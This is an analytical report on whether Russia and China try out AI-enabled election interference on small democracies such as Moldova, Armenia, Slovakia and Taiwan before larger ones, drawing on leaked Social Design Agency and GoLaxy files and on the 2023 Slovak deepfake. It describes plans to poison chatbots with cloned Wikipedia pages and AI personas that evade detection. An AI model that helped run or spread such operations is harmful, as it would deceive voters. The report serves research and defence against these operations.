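# Are smaller democracies proving grounds for AI-enabled election interference?

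## What the testing-ground claim says and how it can be tested

The testing-ground claim is that foreign actors try out AI-enabled interference on small electorates before using it on larger ones. Such interference is a type of influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour in another country. Governments ran these operations long before the internet, and much of the work has moved to social media since Russia's campaigns around the 2016 US presidential election. Since late 2022 their operators have also had generative AI, which can write posts in almost any language, imitate a politician's voice and produce video of things that never happened. Officials, analysts and journalists who make the claim often treat three questions as one: whether foreign actors choose small countries as tests, whether they merely reach small countries first, and whether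 events there help larger democracies prepare.

In *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia*, the American security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) wrote that Russia and China "tend to test their attacks out on smaller countries" before turning them on larger ones. He was writing in October 2023, just after a fake recording of a party leader had circulated in Slovakia in the last two days before an election. He argued that Americans should therefore treat the recording as a "preview" of the following year, but gave no evidence about who had made the recording. Shortly before that, in *AI Disinformation Is a Threat to Elections*, Schneier had said that both states had a history of testing cyberattacks and information operations on smaller countries. He wanted researchers to catalogue the techniques that appeared in places such as Taiwan, warning that otherwise "we're not going to see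 them when they arrive here".

The idea is older than generative AI. In 2017 the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* on years of Russian cyberattacks against Ukraine. Axios (2017) relayed his summary that many analysts believed Russia was using the country as a "cyberwar testing ground". OODA Loop's *Russia’s Cyberwar on Ukraine Is a Blueprint For What’s to Come* reproduces the reasoning of Kenneth Geers, a cybersecurity specialist with ties to NATO, that an attacker could do as much damage as it could in Ukraine "without retaliation or prosecution". Ukraine was not a small country, with more than 40 million people at the time. On this account, it was an attractive target because few outsiders would respond.

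Many later versions of the claim are about Moldova. In the autumn of 2024, after the country's presidential election and its referendum on joining the European Union, the German Marshall Fund's *The Moldovan Testing Ground* started from the premise that the Kremlin tries out disinformation in its "backyard" before using it worldwide. But it said Russia's activity in Moldova "may not have been a dress rehearsal" for the American election, though it might still offer a preview. Sanda Sandu, a Moldovan security expert writing for the Stimson Center in Washington in September 2025, was less guarded, calling Moldova a laboratory and a testing ground and predicting that the tactics would "migrate outward". In an AFP report carried by the Kyiv Post that month, Nicolae Tibrigan of the Romanian Academy called Moldova "a testing ground for Kremlin information warfare in Eastern Europe". Corneliu Bjola,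 who teaches digital diplomacy at Oxford, added that Europe was "the ultimate target", with Romania on the front line.

By June 2026 the label had moved to Armenia, which the title of Gabriele Carrer's *L’Armenia è diventata il banco di prova delle campagne di influenza russe* (2026) calls the proving ground of Russian influence campaigns. In September, Leah Siskind's *Russia’s AI Blueprint Exposes an Authoritarian Playbook* (2026) described the United States as "on track to be the next target". In October, Natalia Drozdiak's *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (2026) reported that US officials and researchers feared the midterms would attract AI tactics already in use abroad, although it was not clear that anyone was yet using them in the midterms.

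### Pilot, precedent, early case

These writers do not all mean the same thing by a test. In the strict sense, a test is a pilot, an operation that someone runs at least partly to learn something for use against a later target. Sandu describes something close to a pilot inside Moldova. The network of Ilan Shor, a fugitive pro-Russian politician, bought votes in the autonomous region of Gagauzia, she writes, and then scaled the method up to national elections. This was a pilot only if the network acted in Gagauzia at least partly to find out what worked, and not just to win there. Learning something along the way is not enough, because any competent organisation learns from experience.

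A test can also be a precedent, where the result itself is the prize. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, uses the word this way. In EDMO's *What You Need to Know About the Election in Moldova*, the country is a "decisive test case for blocking EU enlargement": a Russian success would set a pattern for Ukraine's membership bid. No technique has to travel anywhere for that to be true. (The same text also calls Moldova an "active laboratory", so the two senses sit side by side.)

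Finally, people call a country a test case when a general trend appears there early. Cheap voice cloning was going to reach most elections eventually, and some election had to be among the first. A country can be a test case in this sense without anyone planning it, and the German Marshall Fund came to roughly this view.

One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what the operator would do if there were no larger election. An operator running a pure pilot would have no reason to act, while one seeking a precedent in Moldova would go ahead anyway. Real operations can mix the motives, which makes the testing-ground claim hard to refute. Proof that Moscow wanted Moldova for its own sake would not show that it learned nothing there for use elsewhere, but the operation could then be explained without assuming that it did.

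### Techniques and actors

Influence operations differ from open pressure. During Armenia's 2026 election campaign, international observers saw Russia escalate trade restrictions and threaten economic and security consequences, according to the *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) would class that as coercion, which narrows people's options by threat. Persuasion gives people reasons, while manipulation shapes their decisions without their awareness, often by deceiving them. Influence operations rely mostly on manipulation. They are "inauthentic" because the operator means to mislead an audience, though the content may be accurate.

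Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video made or altered with AI. A deepfake is synthetic audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Operators need accounts to spread such material, and they often pay for amplifier accounts, which share an operation's content but don't create it. Attribution means establishing who ran an operation, and with what confidence. Much of the public evidence comes from takedown reports, in which companies describe accounts they removed for taking part in influence operations. For instance, Meta announced in August 2023 that it had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts tied to a Chinese campaign, as Schneier noted. The campaign was four years old, and its content predated generative AI.

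AI first of all increases the volume of propaganda. A language model can produce large amounts of text on any subject in any tone, which makes propaganda affordable for more governments and for domestic actors. It also translates, so an operator no longer needs a team of fluent Slovak or Armenian writers. Voice-cloning software can imitate a politician from recordings of past speeches. Models can also hold conversations, so they can run what the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calls persona bots, which are accounts that chat about an invented everyday life and only occasionally post something political. By 2026, chatbots were also spreading false claims to their users. The morning after a fake video accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could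 Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

Much of this makes old methods cheaper. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026), from a Helsinki centre that studies hybrid threats, describes networks linked to China and Russia as using AI since at least 2022 to boost their existing tactics. Operators have less reason to pilot a familiar method if AI has only made it cheaper. Cheaper translation would also bring more operations to countries whose languages have few speakers, even if no one was using those countries as a testing ground.

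A few actors recur in the evidence. Storm-1516 is a Russian operation known for staged accusers, deepfakes and fake news sites. The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow firm that works under the direct supervision of Russia's Presidential Administration, according to *Projects 2026* on Khodorkovsky's blog. It runs the cloned news sites known as Doppelgänger, and the United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned it, as Euromaidan Press reported in *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026). Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, is a Russian-aligned campaign that spread a deepfake of Moldova's president performing a mocking rap song. Shor's network, linked to Russian money, allegedly paid Moldovans to post pro-Russian propaganda. The main Chinese operation is Spamouflage, also called Storm-1376, a large network of fake accounts linked to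 the Chinese state.

### Which electorates count as small

A small electorate here means one with fewer than 20 million registered voters. ODIHR provides a direct count for Armenia, and Taiwan's Central Election Commission provides one for Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. IFES, an organisation that supports election authorities, lists a figure for Slovakia's 2023 vote that dates from 2020. For Moldova and Romania, dividing the number of people who voted by the turnout rate gives a good estimate. Moldpres' *Moldova electoral body says voter turnout stays at 52 per cent* (2024) reports that 1,606,000 people voted, or 52.3 per cent of the electorate. CE Report's *Voter Turnout Hits Record in Runoff* reports that 9.6 million Romanians, or 53.39 per cent, voted in the presidential run-off of May 2025.

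| Case | Registered voters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Armenia, 2026 | 2,503,976 | ODIHR |
| Moldova, 2024 | about 3.07 million | calculated from Moldpres |
| Slovakia, 2023 | 4,432,419 (in 2020) | IFES |
| Romania, 2024 | about 18 million (in 2025) | calculated from CE Report |
| Taiwan, 2024 | 19,548,531 | Taiwan's Central Election Commission |

The United States, where the 2026 midterms are the main large case, has well over 150 million registered voters. The 20 million line is a convention but not an arbitrary one, because it falls in a wide gap within the EU, between Romania and Poland (about 29 million voters), and puts every country in the table on the same side. Its weakness is that Taiwan falls below it by only 451,469 voters, and Taiwan is the only one of these cases in which China is the main suspect. A second count at 10 million, which drops Taiwan and Romania and keeps the other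 three, checks whether the result depends on where the line is drawn.

Population size is a proxy for other traits, such as the size of the language voters read and where they live. Taiwan's voters read Chinese, a widely used language, and Moldova's electorate is spread across many countries, with more than a million Moldovans living abroad.

### Why an operator might start small

Cost is the obvious reason to choose a small country. In 2024 remarks carried by European Newsroom, Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, said that Russia had a separate strategy for each EU member state and invested more where it was cheaper to influence more people, such as Slovakia or Bulgaria. Platforms also employ fewer moderators who read Slovak or Armenian than English, and fewer fact-checkers work in those languages, so a crude fake may last longer. A small push matters more in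 a close vote, such as Moldova's referendum on EU membership, which passed with 50.4 per cent. A small country can also do little to punish the culprit. Thomas Rid, another specialist whom *Wired* interviewed in 2017, thought that Russia was testing what it could get away with in Ukraine. On that view, a pilot tests how governments react as much as how it affects voters.

None of these reasons is specific to pilots. Cheap influence and weak defences also attract operators who only want to sway the result in that country. Weak defences also make a pilot a poor test, since a fake that works in Armenian may not work in English. Every public use of a technique gives defenders something to study, which is why Schneier wanted researchers to collect examples. An operator with a really new method might therefore prefer to save it for the election that matters most. But Musulan and colleagues point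 out that operators also learn from exposure, adapting when defenders publish how they detected a campaign.

### Rival explanations

Moldova is the case that testing-ground writers cite most, but it is also the easiest to explain without assuming that Russia is testing anything. Moscow wants to keep the country out of the EU. Sandu says so, and despite its title, Alexander Shulga's *Moldova Is the Testing Ground for Russia's Disinformation Machine* (2025) is mostly about that aim. Shulga reports monitoring in which Kremlin-linked and compromised sources appeared in coverage of Moldova's elections at twice their usual rate in other meddling operations. Sandu estimates that Russia spent €100 million or more before the 2025 election, which would be about €33 for every registered voter. The figure is uncertain, and EDMO cites Moldova's security service for $100 million as an upper limit on one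 channel, cryptocurrency. Even a fraction of that would be a lot to spend on a test. Much of the money also went on vote-buying and street protests, so even if those methods later appeared elsewhere, they would be little evidence about AI.

Operators may instead work everywhere at once. Jourová's remark about a strategy for each country fits this, and so do earlier cases. Schneier dates the present era of election meddling to 2016, when Russia interfered in the US campaign, the largest target. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Storm-1516 made almost the same false accusation against Minnesota's governor Tim Walz in the 2024 campaign as it later made against Talarico, so the earlier use was also in the United States. Working everywhere would still produce a misleading pattern, because small countries are numerous. If three-quarters of a year's elections took place in small countries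 and new techniques appeared in elections at random, about three-quarters of the first uses would be in small countries.

The electoral calendar can produce the same pattern. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the US midterms of November 2022, so every national election in the next two years came before the next American one. Schneier's list for 2023 and 2024 starts with Argentina and Poland, continues through Taiwan, Indonesia, India, the EU and Mexico, and ends with the United States. Slovakia came before the United States because it voted thirteen months earlier. Schneier also listed AI-era elections that, by his account, had passed without serious disinformation problems. They included Ecuador's first round and Greece's national election, although both countries are small and voted early.

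Finally, the fakes may not be foreign. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), covers 215 incidents of generative AI use from the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. It attributes 20 per cent of the incidents to foreign actors and 25 per cent to candidates and parties, while 46 per cent have no known source. Foreign actors were thus responsible for about 37 per cent of the incidents whose source is known, but the unknown 46 per cent could change that share considerably in either direction. IPIE (2025) also built its database from media reports, so it reflects what journalists noticed. The observers in Armenia also found candidates spreading manipulative AI content about their opponents. Inauthentic accounts attacked the government, but ODIHR judged that their material did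 not feature prominently in the campaign debate.

### Intent, order, transfer and warning value

Four tests can separate the claim from its rivals. The most direct is whether operators say they intend their work in small countries as a pilot. Leaked plans, budgets and progress reports can show this, and the leaked SDA files cover one contractor. The claim would gain strong support if an operator named a later, larger target and stated what it hoped to learn from the smaller one. Plans that set separate goals for each small country, and schedule large countries alongside small ones, would count against it. Neither finding would be conclusive, because leaks are partial and contractors may exaggerate a trial's success to please clients.

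The test of order is whether new techniques appear in small countries first. It counts first uses, meaning the earliest documented election-related use of a technique by a given actor. The claim fails this test if new techniques mostly appear in large electorates first, or if small electorates have no more first uses than their share of elections would predict. A pass is weaker evidence for the claim than a failure is against it, because small countries can come first simply by holding their elections earlier. The record is also biased, since researchers watch American elections closely and publish in English, so an early use in a small country may go unnoticed.

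Transfer is the reuse in one country of people, tools or methods already used in another. For the testing-ground claim to hold, the same actor must take a method from a small country to a larger one. Similar fakes in two countries are not enough to show this, since anyone can buy the same voice-cloning software, so the test depends heavily on identifying who was behind each fake. The claim would be weaker if methods stayed where they were first used, moved mainly between small countries, or moved from large countries to small ones.

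Warning value is how much an incident in one country improves forecasts or defences in another. It does not depend on motive, because an accidental preview can help defenders, while a deliberate pilot may not if the operator changes the method before the main event. After Moldova's vote in October 2024, the German Marshall Fund drew specific warnings for the United States about claims of fraud in late-counted votes and hoax bomb threats at polling places. Readers could check these warnings within weeks. Evidence against warning value would be that forecasts based on small-country incidents come true no more often than forecasts made without them. A fair count has to include warnings that came to nothing and warnings that defenders could have written from the American experience of 2016 and 2020 alone.

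## What operators' leaked documents say about their plans

In May 2026 unknown hackers said they had broken into the network of the Social Design Agency, the Kremlin contractor behind Doppelgänger, and published many of its files. Armenia's Fact Investigation Platform, an outlet that specialises in disinformation, first reported on them. Baker and Bengani (2026) counted 73 files in their Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and include project proposals and screenshots of chats and websites. Operators seldom explain publicly why they chose a country, so judging their intent depends on leaks like this one.

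The files show the client as well as the contractor. The chat screenshots come from the account of "Kristin Kiler", according to *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026), and a spreadsheet in the leak identifies her as Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in Russia's Presidential Administration. She discusses funding, exchanges reports on finished operations and waits for approval from "SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. The research group gnidaproject thinks the chat server probably connected all the contractors that the administration uses for propaganda abroad (*Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*). If Moscow were running trials in small countries for later use in large ones, Zakharova would probably know.

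### The cloned encyclopedias

The main planning file, which Khodorkovsky's blog translated under the title "Projects 2026", lists eight projects. One is a fake think tank with a target of 230 texts a month on four websites. Another is a system for collecting posts from 10,000 social media accounts and injecting 2,000 messages a month. A project for France, called "AI News", has a target of 540 videos a month commenting on current events. Two of the eight are clones of Wikipedia, one for Germany and one for Armenia, which the SDA calls self-populating knowledge bases.

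To make a clone, operators first copy a large body of genuine articles, which Wikipedia's licence allows, so that the site looks like an ordinary encyclopedia. They then watch which pages attract the most readers and add their own claims to those pages. Baker and Bengani report that the Armenian proposal included a page accusing a leading politician of invented crimes. Media.am's *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia* (2026) adds that the planners wanted slanted passages even in routine articles, such as those on Yerevan and the judicial system. Operators next push the edited pages up the search results through "behavioural factors", which probably means fake clicks and visits that make a page look popular. Finally, the SDA planned to "train" six AI platforms on the edited articles.

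The SDA cannot retrain another company's chatbot, and the file does not explain what "training" involves. A cloned page can reach a chatbot either in the web text a developer collects to train a new model or through a web search the chatbot runs to answer a question. Carnegie Endowment's *In the Kremlin’s AI Propaganda Blitz, the Noise Is the Signal* (2026) identifies live search as the main target of Russian propaganda, because a false claim then needs only one page that the chatbot finds and accepts.

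There is little evidence that this works on ordinary users. In tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, ten chatbots repeated false Russian claims in about a third of their answers in both 2024 and 2025. But the Carnegie Endowment points out that two-thirds of the 2024 questions were leading or asked outright for disinformation. A study in the *HKS Misinformation Review* used different questions and found much lower rates. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5 per cent supported a false claim, and 8 per cent linked to Pravda, a large network of pro-Russian websites. Only 1 per cent used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The links appeared mostly in answers to niche questions with few reliable sources. Armenian politics is more likely than German politics to raise such questions, so an operator would have a reason to build an Armenian clone even if it had no plans for any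 other country.

### The order of the German and Armenian projects

Projects 2026 contains the same monthly targets for both clones.

| | Germany | Armenia |
|---|---|---|
| Pages already in the database | over 200,000 | over 50,000 |
| Articles to edit each month | 100 | 100 |
| Graphics to make each month | 100 | 100 |
| Search promotions each month | 200 | 200 |
| "Training" of six AI platforms each month | 500 | 500 |

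Germany has about 60 million voters, more than twenty times as many as Armenia. A trial would normally be smaller than the operation it prepares for, but the only difference in size here is the number of copied pages.

The dates do not suggest a trial either. Baker and Bengani found the figure of 200,000 German pages in a plan dated 15 January 2026. In the same month, someone registered three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia. The Armenian proposal is dated 14 April in its file metadata, and Armenia voted on 7 June. The SDA had therefore built the German database three months before the Armenian proposal and almost five months before anyone could see how Armenians had voted.

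That does not mean Germany was the trial for Armenia. The January registrations show that work on the Armenian clone had begun well before April, so the proposal may have been a revised pitch or a request for more money. The proposal forecast 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Three months from 14 April would have ended five weeks after the election, which also suggests that the real start was earlier or that the election was not the only goal.

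The January plan also looks like Projects 2026 or an earlier version of it, because the German figures match. If it was the same file, the Armenian database already held 50,000 pages in mid-January. But the translated text of Projects 2026 may be later, because it describes the think tank's English site as already running, and Laine and colleagues report that the think-tank site in the leaked screenshots dates only from 30 March. The SDA may have updated the file in the spring or moved the think tank to a new address. Either way, it was building the German and Armenian clones at the same time.

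The clones Baker and Bengani found online were all about Armenia, while the German plan gave no addresses. Supporters of the testing-ground claim could argue that the SDA may have been trying the method on live readers in Armenia while the German pages sat unused. But election timing explains the difference at least as well, since Germany had held its federal election in February 2025 and Armenia's was approaching. Projects 2026 also does not make the German launch depend on any measure of success in Armenia, and it sets no date for deciding on it. The SDA did not try out all its new websites on small countries first, either. The Bloomberg reporters also found sites from early 2026 that tracked political opinion in Britain and Germany, similar to a tracker for France in the leaked files.

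The translated file describes an Armenian clone with a database of 50,000 pages and a target of editing 100 articles a month. If the SDA met that target from January, it had edited about 500 articles by the election. Some reports made the clone sound much larger than this. Media.am wrote that it contained more than 50,000 edited pages, and JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* described a goal of more than 50,000 clone websites.

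The German figures changed in a similar way as they passed between outlets. According to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, which relays a report by the news site t-online, the SDA plans to edit about 500 articles a month by hand. In the translated file, 500 is the monthly target for "training" AI platforms. With the correct numbers, the Armenian clone looks like an early-stage project, not a finished technique ready to move to a bigger country.

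### What the planners wanted from each country

Laine and colleagues quote a planning file from May 2023 that sets out aims for the West as a whole. These were to deepen conflicts within Western elites, encourage protest and stir up undecided voters in NATO countries and their "satellites". According to a message elsewhere in the leak, one reason to work in many places at once is that each additional campaign strengthens Russia's image as a global power. By that reasoning, an operation would have been worth running even if Moscow learned nothing from it.

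The plans have different goals in different countries. A project called "Mitteleuropa" was meant to draw Austria, Hungary and Slovakia together and break up the Visegrad Group, in which Hungary and Slovakia cooperate with Poland and the Czech Republic. It also included plans to influence the 2026 elections in Hungary and Slovenia. In Norway, according to gnidaproject, the operators wanted to discredit the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, a conference that Russia had hoped to host. That motive is unrelated to elections in Norway or any other country.

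In Armenia the goal was to turn voters against the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and back towards Russia. A file called "Russian Armenians Decide" argues that many Armenian voters are also Russian citizens and could decide the result, so the SDA aimed a news site, erevan.one, at Armenians living in Russia. According to Media.am, it also placed the servers for the Armenian clone in Turkey so that anyone who discovered the project would blame the Turks. This false trail might persuade Armenians because of their history with Turkey, but would be of little use in Germany.

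The operators' plans included large countries throughout. By January 2025, Zakharova was already updating a colleague on projects in the United States and France. The SDA was interested in large electorates even before that. Laine and Morozova (2024) used an earlier leak to describe its campaign for far-right parties in the European Parliament elections, one of the largest votes in the world, two years before Armenia's. According to Media.am, the United States has also sanctioned the firm over attempts to influence the 2024 American election.

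The closest thing to a trial in the files is a report on a false story from June 2025, in which a fake French news site accused Pashinyan of buying a villa in Marseille for €3.1 million. According to JAMnews, the report credits 17 agents with spreading the story and counts 10.6 million views, compared with 1.1 million for articles that debunked it. A similar report covers false corruption charges against Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Gnidaproject concludes from the content that the Storm-1516 team wrote both reports. Zakharova exchanged them with a contact who used the name "Edward Bernays", after a pioneer of public relations.

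In the passages that reporters have quoted, operators learn from their work, but nobody proposes applying the lessons in another country or names a later target for which the Marseille story was practice. These passages therefore don't establish that the story was a pilot. Operators who measure how far a debunking spreads can still use what they learn elsewhere, and an official who sees reports from several countries is well placed to pass it on.

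Siskind goes further in the article on Russia's "AI blueprint", starting from leaked Russian documents and arguing that Russia, China and Iran share one playbook and that the United States is next. Projects 2026 does not support the prediction about the United States. None of its eight projects targets the country, and the file does not mention the midterms, although the English version of the fake think tank could reach American readers.

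### How reporters checked the files

Media.am warned that someone could have mixed forgeries in with the genuine papers. Most of the files carry no SDA logo, and many have no clear author, so it is often uncertain whether a plan came from the SDA, the Presidential Administration or someone else. European officials and researchers nevertheless told Baker and Bengani they believed the files were genuine. They pointed to the content and style of the proposals, some of which resemble SDA papers that the US Justice Department and European media disclosed in 2024.

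Bloomberg also checked the leak against historical records of the Domain Name System, which translates a website's name into the numerical address of its server. Screenshots in the leak show 42 websites inside the software that the operators used to publish articles. The reporters confirmed from the records that all 42 sites had existed and that almost all of them had used the same Russian address, which also appears in the leaked files. Specialised companies archive the domain records, so a forger could invent a screenshot but would find it very hard to insert old entries into the archives.

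One file can also be checked against events offline. It reports on an operation in September 2025 in which agents left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. It includes photographs of the heads taken before the agents distributed them, and Laine and colleagues note that these pictures had never appeared in public. A Serbian court later convicted three men over the incident. Thomas Rid, a disinformation specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told t-online that he assumed the leak was genuine, according to osna.fm, while Germany's domestic intelligence agency said it was still assessing the material.

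Each of these checks authenticates only part of the leak. Domain records show that websites existed, but not that anyone approved the Armenian proposal or that its page counts are correct. The photographs show that whoever wrote the report on the pigs' heads had inside knowledge, but some of the other files could still be forged.

Verifying the leaked documents cannot fill the gaps in them, which is a bigger problem when the important finding is that something is missing. The SDA is one contractor among several, and the chats come from one official's account. The planners may also avoid writing down their reasons. After the 2024 leak, Zakharova demanded to know why the SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, had taken notes at closed meetings about the "international project". If officials discuss why they choose one country over another at such meetings, the next leak may not include their reasons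 either.

### Contractors and their results

The SDA had every reason to make its own figures look good. It claimed more than 10 million views for the story about Pashinyan's villa and 86 million for one about a luxury apartment in Dubai for Zelensky's mother. A view shows only that a post appeared on someone's screen, not that the person believed it, lived in the target country or could vote there.

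The SDA could count even bad publicity as success. Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, used hacked correspondence between the contractor and the Presidential Administration to show that staff compiled a folder for the administration with both reposts of a false story about Zelensky's yacht and efforts to debunk it. Lyndell, who investigated Doppelgänger for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, concludes that the team has had more failures than successes. The Armenian campaign also failed in its main aim, since Pashinyan won decisively.

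Rid has argued on the Lawfare podcast that fear of influence operations encourages more of them, because so many contractors have entered a field that everyone considers dangerous. Leaked plans for AI systems should be read with particular caution. *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026) describes documents about an AI assistant for Russia's Federal Security Service that would have combined media monitoring with restricted databases, but the contractor never delivered a working system.

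A firm can also use a small project to sell a bigger one, even if nobody planned the first as a trial. The SDA could have presented Armenia to the Kremlin as proof that its clones would work in Germany. The published passages contain no such pitch. That is modest evidence that Armenia was not a pilot, because a contractor would have gained from mentioning one.

### Other Russian leaks

A separate leak concerns the same Armenian election. BlackSeaNews' *Утечка раскрыла план спецслужб РФ по вмешательству в выборы в Армении* relays an investigation by the outlet Blankspot into a Russian intelligence document, the "Anti-Pashinyan" work programme for 2026. The plan was to turn the vote into a personal verdict on Pashinyan, raise the daily reach of pro-Russian messages from one million to three million views, and expand a network of friendly bloggers and influencers from 15 to 40. Some of the bloggers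 would then run for parliament with opposition parties.

Blankspot's journalists said they confirmed that the document came from the files of a Russian intelligence officer who worked in Armenia under cover as an expert. Its stated purpose concerns Armenia, and the main tools in BlackSeaNews' summary are paid influencers, coordinated comments and false-flag operations, which do not depend on AI. The bloggers' move into parliament would also make little sense as part of a trial for use elsewhere, because it was a way to gain lasting influence in Armenia.

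Lyndell's investigation of Doppelgänger covers mostly larger targets. Kiriyenko and Gambashidze set up the Doppelgänger team in 2022, and it ran one campaign aimed at Europe and another aimed at Ukraine. The story about Zelensky's yacht appeared in English on DC Weekly, a fake American news site, and JD Vance, then a senator, alluded to it on a podcast in December 2023. In June 2024 an operative received an order for material to discredit the Paris Olympics. The team's strategists use AI to find the most sensitive issues in each country, and its designers produce deepfakes. A team that looks for each country's weak points has less to gain from rehearsing elsewhere, although it could still reuse its software and staff.

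Another set of files comes from the computers of John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer who lives in Moscow and works for Storm-1516. Hackers published the files on 10 November 2026. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) describes them for the German investigative outlet Correctiv, which had seen them in advance. They contain emails, photographs, messages from several years and a simulation of Dougan's own program for mass-producing disinformation articles with AI.

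Correctiv checked samples against other data where it could, and one person whose email appears in the files confirmed sending it to Dougan. The anonymous source said the data were incomplete. The chats show disputes between Dougan and his superiors, so his account of the work may not be neutral.

From what researchers know of Dougan's career, the operators built their AI-assisted publishing system for a large electorate and later took the approach to a small one, which does not fit a progression from small countries to large ones. Dougan joined the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, the Moscow organisation behind Storm-1516, in 2021. According to gnidaproject, he ran the organisation's fake news sites from late 2023 until late 2024, in the run-up to the American presidential election. Gnidaproject found no clear evidence that he was still running such sites from 2025 onwards. The US Treasury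 says Russian military intelligence supported the building of an AI server and a network of 100 websites for this work. Storm-1516 then set up 100 fake news sites for the German election of February 2025 and at least 175 for Moldova's parliamentary election later that year.

### GoLaxy and China

The main leak about Chinese plans concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Researchers at Vanderbilt University released nearly 400 pages of its documents. The company describes a system that studies what people post, builds profiles of them and creates AI personas that can adapt their messages to each person. Older bot networks mostly posted the same text from many accounts, so platforms could find them by looking for copies. Personas that vary their messages would be much harder to detect.

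The papers link GoLaxy to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. They also show that it collected profiles of 117 members of the US Congress, but they document no campaign in the United States. GoLaxy has denied running a bot network or working on elections.

Of all the leaks, this one seems to fit the testing-ground claim best, with campaigns close to home and information about American politicians stored for later. But China's government has strong reasons other than testing to act in Hong Kong, where it wanted to suppress opposition, and in Taiwan, which it claims as its territory. The profiles of members of Congress could serve a future influence operation, but they would also be useful for lobbying or ordinary intelligence work. The documents would show that Taiwan was a pilot only if they connected GoLaxy's work there with a plan for the United States, and a list of American politicians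 does not make that connection.

Researchers also disagree about how advanced the system was. The Vanderbilt researchers treated the papers as a sign that the era of AI propaganda had arrived. Mareike Ohlberg, a specialist on China's influence abroad, found that fully autonomous systems were still largely in the testing stage. Ohlberg's more cautious reading fits the source better, since a company's description of its own product is partly a sales pitch. Her finding does not by itself prove that Taiwan was a testing ground, because engineers can do much of their testing on stored posts or in private accounts.

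## Slovakia 2023 and Taiwan 2024

Two elections held three and a half months apart did more than leaked plans to popularize the testing-ground claim. In September 2023, a fake recording circulated in Slovakia two days before the parliamentary election. In January 2024, a group linked to the Chinese state used AI content to attack the ruling party in Taiwan's presidential election. Commentators quickly took the Slovak case as a sign of what was coming. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) quotes a description of Slovakia as a "test case" and a prediction by the technology writer Casey Newton that many more countries would soon see the same thing.

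### The recording of Šimečka and Tódová

The recording lasted two minutes and thirteen seconds. Its two voices imitated Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. The speakers seemed to be planning to rig the election by buying Roma votes, manipulating the count and bribing journalists, according to The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), a translated article by the Czech journalist Ondřej Kundra. The video showed only a still picture of the pair, with subtitles because the sound was poor. The voices paused in odd places and Tódová's intonation was sometimes wrong. She thought at first that nobody could believe it, but friends told her that their university-educated colleagues did.

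*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023), written for the Slovak reporting group Investigative Center of Ján Kuciak, reconstructs how the hoax spread. Almost all of the events took place on 28 September.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| After 10:00 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 11:43 | A Russian state news agency carries a spy agency's statement about the Slovak election |
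| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin forwards the video to his public Telegram channel |
| About 15:00 | Peter Marček posts it on two Facebook accounts |
| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start to examine it |
| About 16:00 | Slovak police warn the public about AI fakes |
| Shortly before 22:00 | AFP publishes its finding that the conversation is not authentic |

Harabin is a former president of the Supreme Court who supports Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Marček is a former member of parliament who once visited occupied Crimea. Neither is known to have made the recording. Harabin forwarded it from a private Telegram account called "Gabika Ha", the earliest publicly known source. His channel had forwarded material from that account 27 times since July 2021. Earlier in September, the account had supplied photographs of Harabin meeting supporters at a festival, which suggests that whoever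 ran it had spent the day with him. But that person may only have passed on a file from somewhere else. When reporters asked Harabin about the video, he said he did not remember sharing it.

Slovak law bans campaigning and polling in the last 48 hours before a vote, so the recording appeared when its targets were least able to respond. Kundra writes that the ban stopped the government and the media from publishing specific statements about the recording. The police warned about fake videos and recordings in general, without saying which one had prompted the warning. Even during the ban, Šimečka dismissed the recording as a "colossal, blatant stupidity", Tódová's editor-in-chief wrote that it was a deepfake, and AFP published its article the same evening.

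At the time, Meta's policy on manipulated media banned videos that AI had altered to make people appear to say things they had not said, but it did not cover fake audio. The Slovak file was technically a video, but only the sound was fake. Facebook's response therefore depended on AFP, which checks facts for Meta in Slovakia, and on a request from the Slovak media regulator. The Dial reports that TikTok acted in the afternoon and that Meta began blocking posts late in the evening. Marček's post was still on his profile in November, although Facebook had flagged it as false.

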